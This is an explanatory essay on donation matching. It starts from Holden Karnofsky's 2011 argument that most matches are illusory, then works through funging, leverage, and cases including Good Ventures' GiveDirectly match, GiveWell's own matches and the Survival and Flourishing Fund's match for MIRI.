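# Donation matching and Karnofsky's case for ignoring it

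## Karnofsky's argument that most matches change nothing

In donation matching, one donor, the matcher, offers to give a charity a set amount for each dollar that other people give. The matcher can be a wealthy supporter, a company, a foundation, or sometimes a government. The usual ratio is one to one, which lets the charity tell people that their gifts will be doubled. The offer often has a deadline and a match cap, the most that the matcher will pay. The practice took hold in the 1950s, when some big companies began matching their employees' gifts, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *As More Charities Promote Matching Gifts, Donors Grow Skeptical of Campaign Pleas* (2012), and charities have since extended it to all kinds of appeals.

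In December 2011, Holden Karnofsky argued that donors should ignore matching offers when they choose a charity. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a small number of them to the public. He made the argument in a GiveWell blog post, *Why you shouldn't let "donation matching" affect your giving*, for readers who want their money to do as much good as possible. He suspected that most matchers give the same amount whether or not anyone responds.

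### What a matched dollar adds

The effect of a gift is the difference between what happens when the donor gives and the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the donor had not given. Under a match, the donor's choice may also alter what the matcher pays, so the sum has two parts:

charity's gain = your gift + (what the matcher gives if you give − what the matcher gives if you do not)

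If a donor gives $1 under a one-to-one offer, but the matcher has already decided to give $10,000 whatever anyone else does, the charity gains only $1. Karnofsky calls this an illusory match. In a true match, the matcher gives a dollar that the charity would not have received otherwise, so the charity gains $2. The charity can also gain nothing if a funder has decided what total it should end the year with and tops it up to that figure, as some do. That funder gives a dollar less for each dollar that arrives from elsewhere, which cancels the donor's gift.

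A match can change nothing even when the matcher honors the offer exactly. In *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching*, Jeff Kaufman imagined a foundation that finds a charity with a funding gap of $5 million. The foundation could fill the gap itself, but it hopes to bring in small donors, so it offers to match gifts one to one up to $2.5 million and plans to cover whatever is still missing at the end.

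| Others give | Match | Makeup payment | Foundation's total | Charity receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $5M | $5M | $5M |
| $100K | $100K | $4.8M | $4.9M | $5M |
| $1M | $1M | $3M | $4M | $5M |
| $2M | $2M | $1M | $3M | $5M |
| $2.5M | $2.5M | $0 | $2.5M | $5M |
| $3M | $2.5M | $0 | $2.5M | $5.5M |
| $4M | $2.5M | $0 | $2.5M | $6.5M |

Until others have given $2.5 million, the foundation pays $1 for each $1 they give, but its makeup payment shrinks by $2. A donor who gives $100 therefore saves the foundation $100 and leaves the charity's total unchanged. Past the match cap, a further gift adds only its own amount. Kaufman thought a foundation that planned the makeup payment from the start was less honest than one that decided to be generous after a disappointing campaign, but the donor's $100 has the same effect either way.

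The first five rows show funging (from "fungibility"), in which one donor's gift leads another funder to give less to the same charity, so that the charity gains less than the gift. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) uses the word a little more widely, for any spending on a program that crowds out money from other sources. Funging is usually a matter of probability. GiveWell's staff guessed that without money from the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bednets, the marginal net distribution had only about a 40% chance of going unfunded. On that guess, $1 for nets adds an average of about 40 cents to spending on nets, because another funder would probably have paid for them. In a 2024 reply to readers, GiveWell agreed that such figures were very uncertain but still chose a single best guess for each.

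In a comment under Kaufman's *FarmKind's Illusory Offer* (2024), a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, wrote that people might not give to the fund if they expected each dollar to displace a dollar from Open Philanthropy, its much larger backer. To address this, the two organizations used a match to set Open Philanthropy's share in advance.

### The 2011 post

GiveWell could have run a match of its own that winter. Some donors were already planning six-figure gifts to its recommended charities, and Karnofsky thought they would almost certainly agree to call those gifts matches. He expected the charities to raise more as a result. He refused because it would have felt dishonest to promise readers that their gifts would be doubled when the large gifts were coming anyway. The staff also discussed finding someone who would give only if others did, but everyone they could think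 of who might make a large gift was open to making it unconditionally.

The same gift can be described as a match or as a plain gift. In *Matched Fundraising*, Huck and Rasul (2010) ran an experiment with the Bavarian State Opera, which had €60,000 from an anonymous donor for a youth project. Some operagoers received a letter saying that the donor would support the project with €60,000. Others read that he would give up to €60,000 by adding 50 cents or, in other letters, a full euro to each euro they gave. Huck and Rasul did carry out the matching schemes, and across all 25,000 letters the public gave enough to use up the donor's €60,000. Recipients who read about the match had no way of knowing that the opera could describe the same money as a plain gift.

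Karnofsky distinguished two kinds of real match from the illusory kind. In a coordination match, a project needs a fixed total to go ahead, and a large funder contributes only if others supply the rest. In an influence match, the matcher wants other people to support a particular charity and commits to withholding the money unless they do.

He doubted that many advertised matches were coordination matches. A funder might well tell a charity in private, "I'll give $100,000 if you can raise the remaining $900,000." But that is only about 11 cents for each dollar raised, which makes a poor advertisement. Even a funder who covers half the cost does not match each dollar as it comes in, as "Each $1 you give will be matched by $1" implies. Suppose a project needs $1 million and the funder will pay half once the public has paid half. If the public gives $300,000, the funder pays nothing. If it gives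 $700,000, the funder would have paid even without any one small donor's gift. A gift triggers the funder's $500,000 only if it brings the public's total up to $500,000. Building campaigns do work this way. CharityWatch's *Your Donation Will Be Matched! Well, Not Really* (2022) describes a $20 million hospital wing for which a donor pledges $5 million on condition that others commit the remaining $15 million.

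That left influence matches and illusory ones. Karnofsky guessed that illusory matches were the norm because they are the easiest to offer, needing only a donor who was going to give anyway, and because donors tend not to ask which kind they are being offered. A fundraiser who persuades a matcher to make a gift truly conditional therefore risks losing the money, while a rival with an illusory match can make all the same claims in its appeal.

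Karnofsky advised donors to support the most effective charity they could find, and neither to choose nor to avoid a charity because of a match. He made an exception for employers that match gifts to any charity. He also left open the possibility that GiveWell would one day offer matches, provided it told donors which kind they were. GiveWell later did offer matches.

### The objection to influence matches

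Karnofsky objected to the incentives that influence matches create, even though simple arithmetic favors responding to them, since each $1 given puts $2 in the charity's account. The matcher draws the donor towards a charity that the donor may think second best, merely by attaching a condition to a gift. If the condition works, the matcher has a reason to attach one next time, and so do other large donors who had been giving unconditionally. Karnofsky suggested that small donors, instead of rewarding this tactic by responding, might fight back by making conditional offers of their own in favor of the best charity they know.

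Vipul Naik was not persuaded. He commented under the post that the matcher does try to influence others but pays for that influence in full. He could not see how this differed from a supplier offering a charity 50% off, which lowers the price, something a sensible donor takes into account. He added that small donors also benefit from the checking the large donor has done.

Karnofsky accepted the comparison with a supplier but thought the same objection applied to the supplier. In both cases there is a short-run gain, but the donor's response encourages people to put conditions on help they might have given freely. He treated the point about checking as a separate matter. Other commenters later addressed it, observing that a large, public, unconditional gift shows at least as much confidence in a charity as a conditional one.

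Naik's argument is stronger for a single transaction. Karnofsky's argument concerns later transactions and depends on how closely matchers watch the response. They will hardly notice one small donor's refusal. Karnofsky seems to have seen this. Replying to a reader who proposed threatening to spend unmatched money on a party, he defended his refusal as a policy that would work if enough others adopted it. It is plausible that large donors turn unconditional gifts into conditional ones when matches succeed, but he offered no evidence that they do, and nobody in the exchange could say how strong the effect was.

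He then gave Naik a case to consider. A donor is choosing between a charity that GiveWell recommends and another that seems at least half as good. The second has a 2:1 match, so the matcher promises $2 for each $1. Should the donor switch? Karnofsky listed what to weigh and left the sum undone, but it is short. Count $1 at the first charity as worth 1, and suppose that the second is exactly half as good. If the match is real, the donor's dollar brings the second charity $3, worth 1.5. If it is illusory, the dollar brings $1, worth 0.5. With a probability *p* that the match is real, the expected value is

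½ × (1 + 2*p*) = ½ + *p*

and this beats the first charity only if *p* is above one half. The sum counts only money that reaches the two charities. It leaves out the harm to incentives, and also whatever good the matcher's $2 would have done elsewhere.

More generally, if the second charity is a fraction *q* as good as the first and the match is *m* to one, the donor should switch only when *p* is greater than (1/*q* − 1)/*m*. For a charity half as good with a one-to-one match, the threshold is 1, so even a match that is certainly real only makes the two options equal. For a charity 80% as good, the threshold is one in four. A one-to-one match can therefore change the donor's choice only if the charities differ in value by less than a factor of two. How often charities are that close is disputed. Kaufman held that they vary dramatically in effectiveness. The writer Brian Tomasik, whom Kaufman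 cites as a skeptic about 1,000-fold differences, suspected that many charities differ by at most about 10 to 100 times, and probably by less than about five times within one field. Those are upper limits, so some pairs could still be within a factor of two. A donor loses nothing by ignoring a one-to-one match when the gap is wider than that, but should hesitate when two favorites are nearly equal and there is some reason to trust the match.

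### From matches to leverage

After the supplier comparison, Karnofsky turned to a broader claim. Charities often tell donors that a gift is "leveraged", meaning that it causes other people to spend money too. In GiveWell's *Leverage in charity*, also from December 2011, he began with two charities that GiveWell knew well. The Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats intestinal parasites, had received a donation of its main drug from the aid group World Vision. It told GiveWell that $1 now bought more than $1 of treatment, because the drug was in effect free and donors paid only for delivery. The Against Malaria Foundation did the reverse, buying nets and requiring partners to pay for shipping and distribution. The partners' money went further because the nets were free to them, and the donors who bought the nets could say the same of their own money because the partners paid for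 delivery.

Both sides of a project can therefore claim leverage over each other, and Karnofsky took this to an absurd conclusion. Suppose a charity asks 50 million people for $1 each, on the condition that all the others give. It can truthfully tell each person that without their dollar the whole $50 million will be lost, a ratio of 50 million to one. If each donor believes they caused the full $50 million, their claims add up to $2.5 quadrillion, even though the campaign raised only $50 million.

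When two funders each give because the other does, one of them may be drawing money out of the other. Karnofsky called them the leverager and the leveragee, and he knew of no reliable way to tell which was which. World Vision, for example, might have paid for delivery too if it had not learned that donating only the drugs would bring in another funder. But he concluded that the higher the claimed leverage, the more likely it is that someone is leveraging you. If another funder puts in $9 for your $1, it is already covering 90% of the project and might well have covered the last 10%, so your gift may only have saved it a dollar, as in Kaufman's table. If it puts in 10 cents for your $1, it probably would not have paid for everything alone, and it is more likely that your dollar drew the 10 cents in.

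GiveWell's later work supports this only in part. In 2011 its staff avoided the problem by counting every cost of a program equally, whoever paid. By the end of 2017 they were estimating what each charity's other funders would otherwise have done. GiveWell reported that this made the Against Malaria Foundation look 20% less cost-effective than the old method had, because other funders would have covered some of its distributions. It made the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative look twice as cost-effective, because GiveWell's staff judged that most of the resources from governments and drug companies would otherwise have gone to less valuable uses. Those funders bore about 60% of the costs, or $1.50 for each dollar from anyone else, a ratio that fits Karnofsky's warning sign. These estimates are partly guesswork, as GiveWell says, but they suggest that the ratio alone is a weak guide.

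### How common are illusory matches?

Karnofsky presented his view of the average match as a guess and gave no data. Some of the people who replied to him had run matches themselves, and one regular matcher disagreed entirely with the post. He said the charities would have received something from him anyway, but each time the success of the match led him to give more than he had planned. His matches fall between illusory and true. A matcher who had planned to give $10,000 and ends up matching $15,000 has added $5,000, or about 33 cents for each dollar from the public. For such matches, the *p* in the sum above can stand for the share of the matching money that is new, and a charity half as good with a 2:1 match is the better choice only if that share is more than half.

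A charity worker made a similar point in 2024, in the discussion under Kaufman's post on FarmKind, a platform that adds bonuses to gifts for animal charities. The commenter had worked at three or four nonprofits that ran matches, and knew of only one case in which the charity expected the full sum regardless of what other donors did. The commenter added that charities often propose a match to persuade the matcher to give more. Kaufman's own experience was different. He had once co-sponsored a match at work, and he told colleagues outright that it was illusory and that the sponsors would give regardless.

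Even if a match leads the matcher to give more, it does not follow that other donors' gifts bring in extra matching money. *A Great Match* (Walker, 2016) studied the Big Give, a British website whose Christmas campaign asks charities to collect pledges from their own major donors and then uses the pledges as matching money. A quarter of the charities reported that their regular major donors gave more than usual when asked to pledge, and 62% reported receiving some new money from the pledging. The Big Give helped to commission the study. Even if the reports are accurate, they show only that the prospect of a match can increase the amount pledged. If a charity would keep the pledges after a poor campaign, a member of the public who gives £1 still adds only £1.

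Karnofsky's argument depends on what matchers do when the public falls short, and accounts from the charity world support him. Fundraisers told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2012 that charities often receive the whole of a matching gift whether or not they reach the goal. A public radio station may announce that a donor will match up to $10,000 in the next hour, and in many cases the donor pays the $10,000 however much listeners give. Many charities never settle with the matcher in advance whether the gift is conditional. CharityWatch describes how a charity can keep the whole gift even under a binding agreement. A board member gives $5,000 that the charity may use only for matching, and the public gives $4,200. The board member is entitled to ask for $800 back, but loyal supporters seldom do. Neither account includes an estimate of how often this happens.

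Some matches do appear to have real conditions. Walker cites an evaluation of a matching program run by the foundation Atlantic Philanthropies, in which 23 of 38 grantees had met or expected to meet their full target. Eight did not expect to, and another five met theirs only after the terms changed, for instance to allow more time. The figures don't show whether Atlantic withheld the money that the eight failed to claim. Ben Kuhn, who surveyed donors about matching, also tried to check whether two matches were real. He judged one real at the margin, based on the wording of GiveWell's announcement, and the other only partly real, based on information he could not cite publicly.

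The closest thing to a measurement is a live poll of 122 nonprofit professionals, published in MatchNice's *The Matching Mirage* and repeated by the rating service Charity Navigator. Of those polled, 55% did not believe that advertised matches depend on other people's gifts, and 70% believed that charities present money they have already secured as a match. A majority therefore shared Karnofsky's suspicion. But the poll measured opinions rather than counting campaigns, and MatchNice sells matching tools that it advertises as trustworthy. About half of the respondents also said they did not know the difference between a match and a challenge gift, a large gift that a donor makes unconditionally and announces to encourage others, so some may have been thinking of openly unconditional gifts.

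There seems to be no better evidence, as nobody appears to have sampled matching campaigns and recorded what the matchers paid when the public gave too little to meet the match. Charities could supply the figures, but the Chronicle's reporter found that they rarely tell donors when a match has fallen short.

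## Matches designed to add money

A matcher can remove some of this doubt by publicly committing, before the campaign, to keep any matching funds that go unclaimed. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, did so in December 2013. It offered to match gifts to GiveDirectly, a charity that transfers cash to very poor households in Kenya and Uganda. It would match them one to one until the end of January, up to $100,000 per donor and $5 million in total. Good Ventures' *Our Giving Season Plans* (2013) called these "true" matching funds, which it would pay only if others gave, and classed the offer as an influence match in Karnofsky's sense. Good Ventures wanted to bring GiveDirectly new individual donors so that the charity would not depend on a few large ones.

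GiveWell had taken part in the discussions, and its staff disagreed about the match. According to GiveWell's *Good Ventures matching gift to GiveDirectly and grants to top charities*, Karnofsky and his co-founder Elie Hassenfeld recommended against it because they thought the money would do more good if the foundation saved it for a later opportunity. Their colleague Alexander Berger recommended in favor. The disagreement is some evidence that the match was real, since two of the foundation's close advisers wanted it to save the $5 million for something else. GiveWell also believed that if donors claimed the full match, Good Ventures would give more to the recommended charities that year than it would have without the match, though it did not say how much more.

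GiveWell admitted that the match was in tension with the 2011 post. It still held that a fully rational donor would ignore most matches, but argued that many of the people Good Ventures hoped to reach did not think about giving that way, and that the offer did not mislead them. In 2011 Karnofsky had written that GiveWell might use an influence match to counteract other charities' matches and to raise money from people who like having their gifts matched. None of this addresses his objection to the incentives that influence matches create.

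In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman raised the narrower problem that donors who were going to give anyway would use up the match without serving its purpose. He pointed to a matching grant from the investor Peter Thiel that paid $3 for each $1 from people giving more than $5,000 for the first time, and $1 for each $1 from everyone else. GiveWell later restricted its own matches to first-time donors.

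### The match cap

GiveDirectly's *Good Ventures matching challenge* (2014) reported that more than 4,000 people gave a total of $5,019,543. Good Ventures paid the full $5 million match. Because donations exceeded the match cap by $19,543, the other gifts would still have claimed all the matching money if any one gift smaller than that had been missing. A $100 gift therefore added only $100 and brought in no matching money. Without the largest gift, which was $100,000, donations would have fallen $80,457 short of the cap, so that gift brought in about 80 cents of matching money per dollar.

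If Good Ventures would otherwise have kept its money, the donors together brought in all $5 million, even though almost none of them brought in anything individually. The individual effects add up to far less than the total, which is the reverse of Karnofsky's campaign with 50 million donors.

Donors have to decide before they know the final total. For a small gift under a one-to-one match,

expected gain per $1 = 1 + *p* × *q*

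Here *p* is the chance that, without the gift, the public would fall short of the cap, and *q* is the chance that the matcher would then keep the unclaimed money. Their product replaces the single probability that a match is real, written *p* in the earlier sum. Suppose a donor in mid-January sees a 40% chance of a shortfall and is 90% sure that Good Ventures would keep any unclaimed money. The expected gain is 1 + 0.4 × 0.9, or $1.36. If the public is certain to reach the cap, the gain is $1, the same as under an illusory match.

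A public commitment like Good Ventures' raises *q*. It does nothing for *p*, which falls as a campaign becomes more popular.

### When a large funder fills the gap

The 1 in the formula assumes that the donor's own dollar adds a full dollar. Funging can reduce that amount even without a match. Good Ventures faced this problem in 2013 with the unconditional grants it made alongside the match. It could have waited until January and topped up each charity to the minimum GiveWell wanted the charity to raise, but this would have canceled out individual gifts below that minimum. Good Ventures was uncomfortable with what donors might see as a transfer from them to the foundation. Instead, it announced its grants before most people gave, set them at about 75% of the minimum, and promised not to top up afterwards.

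A year later Karnofsky described the general problem in GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"*. Alice and Bob are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns first that Bob will pay, she has a reason to give her money elsewhere, and the same is true for Bob. Each therefore does better by keeping quiet and waiting. Karnofsky thought they should tell each other the truth and each pay half.

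GiveWell had just dealt with a case like this. A donor disclosed a plan to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative. GiveWell thought the charity should receive at most $6.3 million in total, while the donor's limit was $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted the gift towards its own limit, the charity would have received $6.3 million, the same as without the donor. If the donor had kept quiet until the season was over, the charity would have received $7.3 million. They agreed on $6.8 million, so the donor's $1 million added $500,000.

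A foundation can't negotiate like this with thousands of small donors. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compared three policies the foundation could follow instead. Topping up would fill every funding gap but give individuals a reason to stop donating. Matching would encourage them to donate, but how much the foundation gave, and to whom, would depend on their choices. Under splitting, the foundation would pay a fixed share of the gap whatever anyone else did. GiveWell chose splitting, except for the most urgent gaps, which it wanted Good Ventures to fill completely. It recommended about $44.4 million that year, half of the gaps it considered both good enough for the foundation and suitable for individual donors.

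GiveWell believed that splitting avoided funging. In 2016 Shulman, who did some consulting for GiveWell, argued that this was true only within a single season. Suppose a charity still needs next year whatever it fails to raise this year, and the foundation again pays half. A $100 gift makes next year's gap $100 smaller, so the foundation gives $50 less. The following year's gap is $50 smaller, so the foundation gives $25 less, and the year after that it gives $12.50 less. After three years, the $100 gift has added only $12.50 to the charity's total funding.

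The loss is smaller if some needs lapse when nobody meets them. If a fraction *d* of the unmet need lapses each year, a gift of $100 eventually adds

$100 × 2*d* / (1 + *d*)

which is about $18 if a tenth lapses each year and $67 if half does. The gift counts only as far as it pays for something that would otherwise have gone unfunded for good.

Shulman's calculation assumes that Good Ventures recalculates its half exactly. GiveWell had conceded in 2014 that a gift might reduce the next year's grant from Good Ventures, but considered the link very rough, because circumstances change and the foundation prefers round numbers. A gift can also help a charity grow and so need more money later. Still, one long-time supporter told GiveWell that all donations become fungible over time, and GiveWell's history with the Against Malaria Foundation is consistent with this. GiveWell first recommended the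 charity in 2011, and by 2013 judged that it had limited room for more money.

The fixed-share plan lasted one year. From 2016, Good Ventures set its support for GiveWell's charities out of an overall budget, regardless of the size of their funding gaps. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, recommended $50 million for that year and left splitting in place as the default for hard cases elsewhere. With a set budget, a small donor's gift should not change the foundation's total, though it could still affect how the foundation divides the money.

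### GiveWell's own matches

GiveWell began matching gifts itself in late 2019, mainly to find out which podcast advertisements worked. Until then, it had relied on donors to name the podcast in an optional text box, and it thought this missed many listeners. A match gave listeners a reason to donate through a page GiveWell had set up for their podcast. GiveWell's *We're offering matching funds to new donors via podcasts. Here's why* set out the terms. First-time donors could have up to $1,000 matched, from $100,000 put up by a donor who GiveWell felt confident would not otherwise have given to its operations that year. The pool later grew to $250,000 from four matchers, and 740 new donors claimed all of it, an average of about $340 each.

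In 2020 GiveWell announced that it would run matches regularly and described how it would vet the matchers. Staff would approach people who wanted to help GiveWell reach a wider public and ask them for an extra gift. They would compare each offer with the person's past giving and with what they expected the person to give in 2020, and explain that GiveWell wanted only money it would not otherwise receive. GiveWell would accept only as much as other donors matched, either by having the matcher wait to give until the campaign ended or by returning the unmatched money.

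GiveWell acknowledged that it could never be certain. It also expected the vetting to become harder, because regular donors might start holding back their gifts until they could offer them as matches. Karnofsky had raised this incentive problem in 2011.

One reader, Kendal, proposed a stricter arrangement. The matcher would pay the money into an account held by a third party, and any money the public's donations didn't match would go to a different charity named in advance. This would prevent the matcher from quietly giving GiveWell the full sum anyway, but it wouldn't show whether the matcher had already planned to give GiveWell the money.

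Kaufman focused on that second question. In *GiveWell Donation Matching* (2021), he wrote that GiveWell's method was much better than the usual illusory match but fell below the standard he expected of an organization known for checking charities' claims. It was essentially taking the matcher's word. After he shared a draft, GiveWell described its current vetting to him, and he found it better than he had guessed but still too weak to support the claim. He suggested that GiveWell turn down some would-be matchers and check that they did not spend the money on anything similarly good. (Kaufman's wife was on GiveWell's board, and he noted that she had no input.)

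This would be a more direct test than studying past donations, because it would show what people do when they cannot be matchers. But GiveWell would lose the gift of any rejected matcher who then gave nothing, so the more genuine the matches, the more the test would cost. With only four matchers, as in 2019, one or two refusals would also provide very little evidence. GiveWell does have a plausible source of true matches. In the discussion of Kaufman's post, a donor who had funded matches wrote that they would rather have the money held for matching, spent on marketing or returned than sent directly to a recommended charity.

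GiveWell has since changed what it does with unclaimed money. Under the policy on its donation page (2015), which staff last updated in September 2026, matchers pay into a pool, and anything left after one campaign stays there for later ones. This weakens the link between a particular gift and the matching money. GiveWell may never have received any of the pool without the matching program, but if a new donor doesn't claim $100 this December, GiveWell still has the $100 and can use it to match someone else next year. The donor may therefore affect when GiveWell uses the money more than whether it does. The donor's effect is larger if the pool tends to run out, because each claim then means GiveWell has to ask for more money sooner.

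The donor may also influence where the matching money goes. In December 2025, on a page for viewers of the YouTube channel Kurzgesagt, GiveWell offered to match up to $100 from each first-time donor, and the matching money went to the fund the donor chose. Ben Rachbach, a former GiveWell employee, wrote in 2020 that this feature would make a match feel true to him. Choosing the fund matters most to donors who think one of GiveWell's options is much better than another.

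On the page that describes the pool, GiveWell still advises people not to let a match at another organization affect where they donate, and links to the 2011 post.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's match for MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of the dangers of superintelligent AI, ran a fundraiser in December 2025 with a goal of $6 million. MIRI (2025) told donors that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose grants that year came from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, would match the first $1.6 million one to one. MIRI would receive the grant only if donors matched it.

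Late in the month, gifts stood at about $273,000. In an online discussion, a donor calculated that at this pace MIRI would lose more than $1.2 million of the match. A part-time employee of the fund replied that any money MIRI failed to match would go back to Tallinn. The employee also guessed that if MIRI had not asked for a match, the fund would have given it "less, but not a lot less". So MIRI would probably have received most of the money as an ordinary grant without a match. But once the match was offered, MIRI could lose the money, which is what matters to a donor deciding whether to give.

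The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* describes a matching pledge as another way of structuring money that an applicant might otherwise receive as a standard grant. The fund gives extra weight to applicants who ask for a pledge when it calculates grants, because it values the outside money that a pledge attracts. Karnofsky had no evidence in 2011 that funders make unconditional gifts conditional to sway other donors, but this fund does so openly and rewards charities for agreeing to it.

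The fund pays even if the charity meets only part of its goal, as long as at least $10,000 of matching money is due in a quarter. It checks the charity's donation records first. An outside gift counts even if the donor had promised it before the pledge or never heard of the match. Such gifts use up the cap and so lower *p* for everyone else. The pledges are also not legally binding, so there is some doubt that the fund will pay.

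Charities choose the most that the Survival and Flourishing Fund will add to each $1 donated, from 25 cents to $4. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 29 matching pledges, 22 of them at one to one and five at lower rates.

Another participant in the discussion pointed out that if MIRI was going to reach the $1.6 million cap anyway, one more gift would not bring in any extra money from the fund. MIRI did reach it, and its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports a final total of $1,802,437, including $582,427 on December 31. On those figures, gifts totaled only about $1.22 million at the start of the last day, so a donor that morning had good reason to think that part of the match would go unclaimed. In hindsight, MIRI would still have secured the full match if any one gift of less than about $200,000 had been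 missing.

The margin may have been smaller than that. In January MIRI had counted just over $1.6 million, and the later total includes money that arrived in early 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules normally count only what a charity receives before the deadline. But the amount at stake may also have been less than $1.6 million. The fund listed a matching pledge of $1,392,000 for MIRI, and the rest came from a $215,000 grant awarded earlier. If that grant did not depend on other gifts, donors needed to give only $1,392,000 to claim the whole pledge.

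In January 2026, an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to complete the fundraising goal. If this donor would have filled any gap, the December gifts and the matching money they released only reduced the amount the donor had to give, as in Kaufman's table. A participant in the December discussion had wondered whether funders were ready to step in, but called the idea pure speculation. MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 raising the missing money, and it did not report whether the donor would have covered a larger shortfall.

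## What the matching money would otherwise have done

A match may do no extra good even when the charity would not otherwise have received the matched dollar. That depends on the fallback use, meaning what the matcher does with the money if nobody claims it. In *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching*, Jeff Kaufman argued that donors should give weight to a match only to the extent that the fallback use is worse by their own values.

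His test changes the earlier sum from dollars to value. For a gift of $1 that really does bring in matching money at *m* to one,

value of the gift = *V* + *m* × (*V* − *F*)

Here *V* is the good that a dollar does at this charity and *F* is the good it does in the fallback use, both as the donor judges them. With a one-to-one match, the donor's $1 does as much good as an unmatched $2 if the fallback use is worthless. If the fallback use is half as good as the charity, the $1 does as much good as an unmatched $1.50, and if the two uses are equally good, the match adds nothing. If the fallback use is better than the charity, the match does harm, and if it is twice as good, that harm cancels the good done by the donor's own dollar.

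In Karnofsky's example, a donor is offered a 2:1 match at a charity half as good as their favorite. If the match is certainly real and we ignore what the matching money would otherwise have done, giving $1 to the matched charity does 1.5 times as much good as giving it to the favorite. But suppose the matcher would otherwise have given the $2 to another charity that is also half as good as the favorite. The match then adds nothing, and the donor's dollar does half as much good as it would at the favorite. Switching to the matched charity does more good only if each matching dollar would otherwise have done less than a quarter as much good as a dollar at the favorite.

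Kaufman described a spectrum of matchers. The funder at one end cancels out the donor's gift, like the foundation in his table that makes up any shortfall. The next funder pays the same amount whatever the donor gives. The third responds to the gift but would otherwise have supported something the donor values about as much, and the funder at the far end would otherwise have supported something the donor values much less. The two middle funders leave the donor in the same position, since in both cases a $100 gift does $100 worth of good.

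The same test applies when a funder responds to a $100 gift by giving the charity $100 less. The funder can now spend that $100 elsewhere, and if the alternative is as good as the charity, the donor has lost nothing. Donors who share a funder's values therefore have less reason to seek out its matches or worry about funging.

### What counts as a counterfactual donation

Kaufman had a strict view of which fallback uses are acceptable. In *What should "counterfactual donation" mean?* (2017), he imagined promising a "counterfactual" $50 to the Against Malaria Foundation if you do some task, and listed ten things he might do with the money if you don't:

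1. give the foundation the $50 anyway
2. give it $49
3. give it the $50 tomorrow
4. give the $50 to another bednet charity
5. give it to another of GiveWell's top charities
6. give it to another group popular with effective altruists, people who try to do the most good with their money and time
7. give the foundation an extra $50 next year
8. do the same without having planned to, because the money is still there and the charity still looks good
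9. spend the $50 on himself
10. burn it

Kaufman would allow only the last two. The eighth is honest but still fails, because the other person cannot reason as if the task caused the donation. He conceded that his standard might be too high for anyone to use the word. In July 2026 he added an option he would accept, a gift to a charity that the other person thinks is far less effective. A commenter called Larks had suggested much the same in 2021, under the copy of *What should "counterfactual donation" mean?* on a discussion forum.

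Ben Kuhn, whose survey of donors had prompted Kaufman's earlier post, used a narrower definition, calling a match counterfactually valid if the same charity would not otherwise have received the money. He was concerned about honesty, and thought it much worse for a matcher to hide a plan to give this charity $5 million regardless than to leave out that unclaimed money would go to something similar next year. Kaufman agreed about the honesty but replied that a donor deciding whether to respond to the match gains almost nothing in either case. Kuhn answered that perhaps they disagreed only about what "counterfactually valid" should mean.

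Kuhn's definition is enough to determine whether a charity's claim about doubling donations is true. A donor choosing between charities also needs Kaufman's test, which requires knowing how the matching money would otherwise be used. Kuhn (2015), in *Results from a survey of people's views on donation matching*, advised matchers to tell donors where any unmatched money would go.

### Foundations with good alternatives

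The Good Ventures match for GiveDirectly meets Kuhn's definition but does poorly on Kaufman's test. Kaufman reasoned that a foundation trying to do as much good as it can will not be swayed much. If it thought GiveDirectly was a better use of money than anything it expected to find later, it would give GiveDirectly more until that stopped being true. The last dollar given to GiveDirectly should then do about as much good as a dollar kept for later.

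Good Ventures in fact expected to find "substantially better giving opportunities" in later years. For a donor who agreed, *F* was higher than *V*. If later grants would do one and a half times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly, then $1 to GiveDirectly plus the matching dollar did only 50 cents' worth of good overall. This leaves out the foundation's hope of attracting new donors who would keep giving. It also assumes the donor shares the foundation's values. As Kaufman noted, someone who cares far more about people alive today than about future generations could gain by getting the foundation to spend now.

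In the comments on GiveWell's 2013 announcement, Carl Shulman said he thought new donors were valuable mainly because they spread the word, and that this depended more on how many there were than on how much each gave. Committed donors already planned to spread the word.

Shulman suggested that committed donors leave the match to newcomers and put their own money in a trust or a donor-advised fund, an account that holds charitable money until the donor decides where to send it. If Good Ventures had $10,000 more, it would save nearly all of it for later, and a donor who trusted its judgment could do the same. He made exceptions for causes that Good Ventures could not easily fund, such as the operations of GiveWell, which limited the foundation's share of its budget to stay independent. Karnofsky tended to agree but called it a judgment call.

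The philosopher Richard Chappell raised the same objection to GiveWell's own matches in 2020. He commented that even a true match might not bring a true benefit if the matchers would otherwise have given to a comparably effective organization, and he was not sure that such a match differed much from an ordinary one. GiveWell replied that it had mainly checked whether a matcher would have given to GiveWell or its recommended charities anyway. It preferred not to draw money from causes that might be equally good, but it found it hard to tell where else matchers would have given, or how good those charities were if they worked in fields GiveWell didn't know well.

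GiveWell was therefore checking for something close to Kuhn's definition. GiveWell may find the stricter test especially hard to meet, because people who volunteer to fund its matches probably care about cost-effectiveness and so have other good uses for their money. Another commenter, Sheridan, could hardly imagine a GiveWell matcher who would not have donated anyway, but thought companies were a plausible exception because they give partly for publicity.

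### Employer matches

Kaufman's rule of thumb was to respect a match only if it is open to any charity. Employer matches are the most familiar example. Brian Tomasik reported in 2012 that Microsoft would match each employee's donations to any registered US charity, up to $12,000 a year.

Karnofsky had a different reason for making an exception for these matches in 2011. He argued that a company willing to match a gift to any charity isn't steering its employees. He classed employer matches limited to certain charities as influence matches, and advised employees to press their employers to change the policy.

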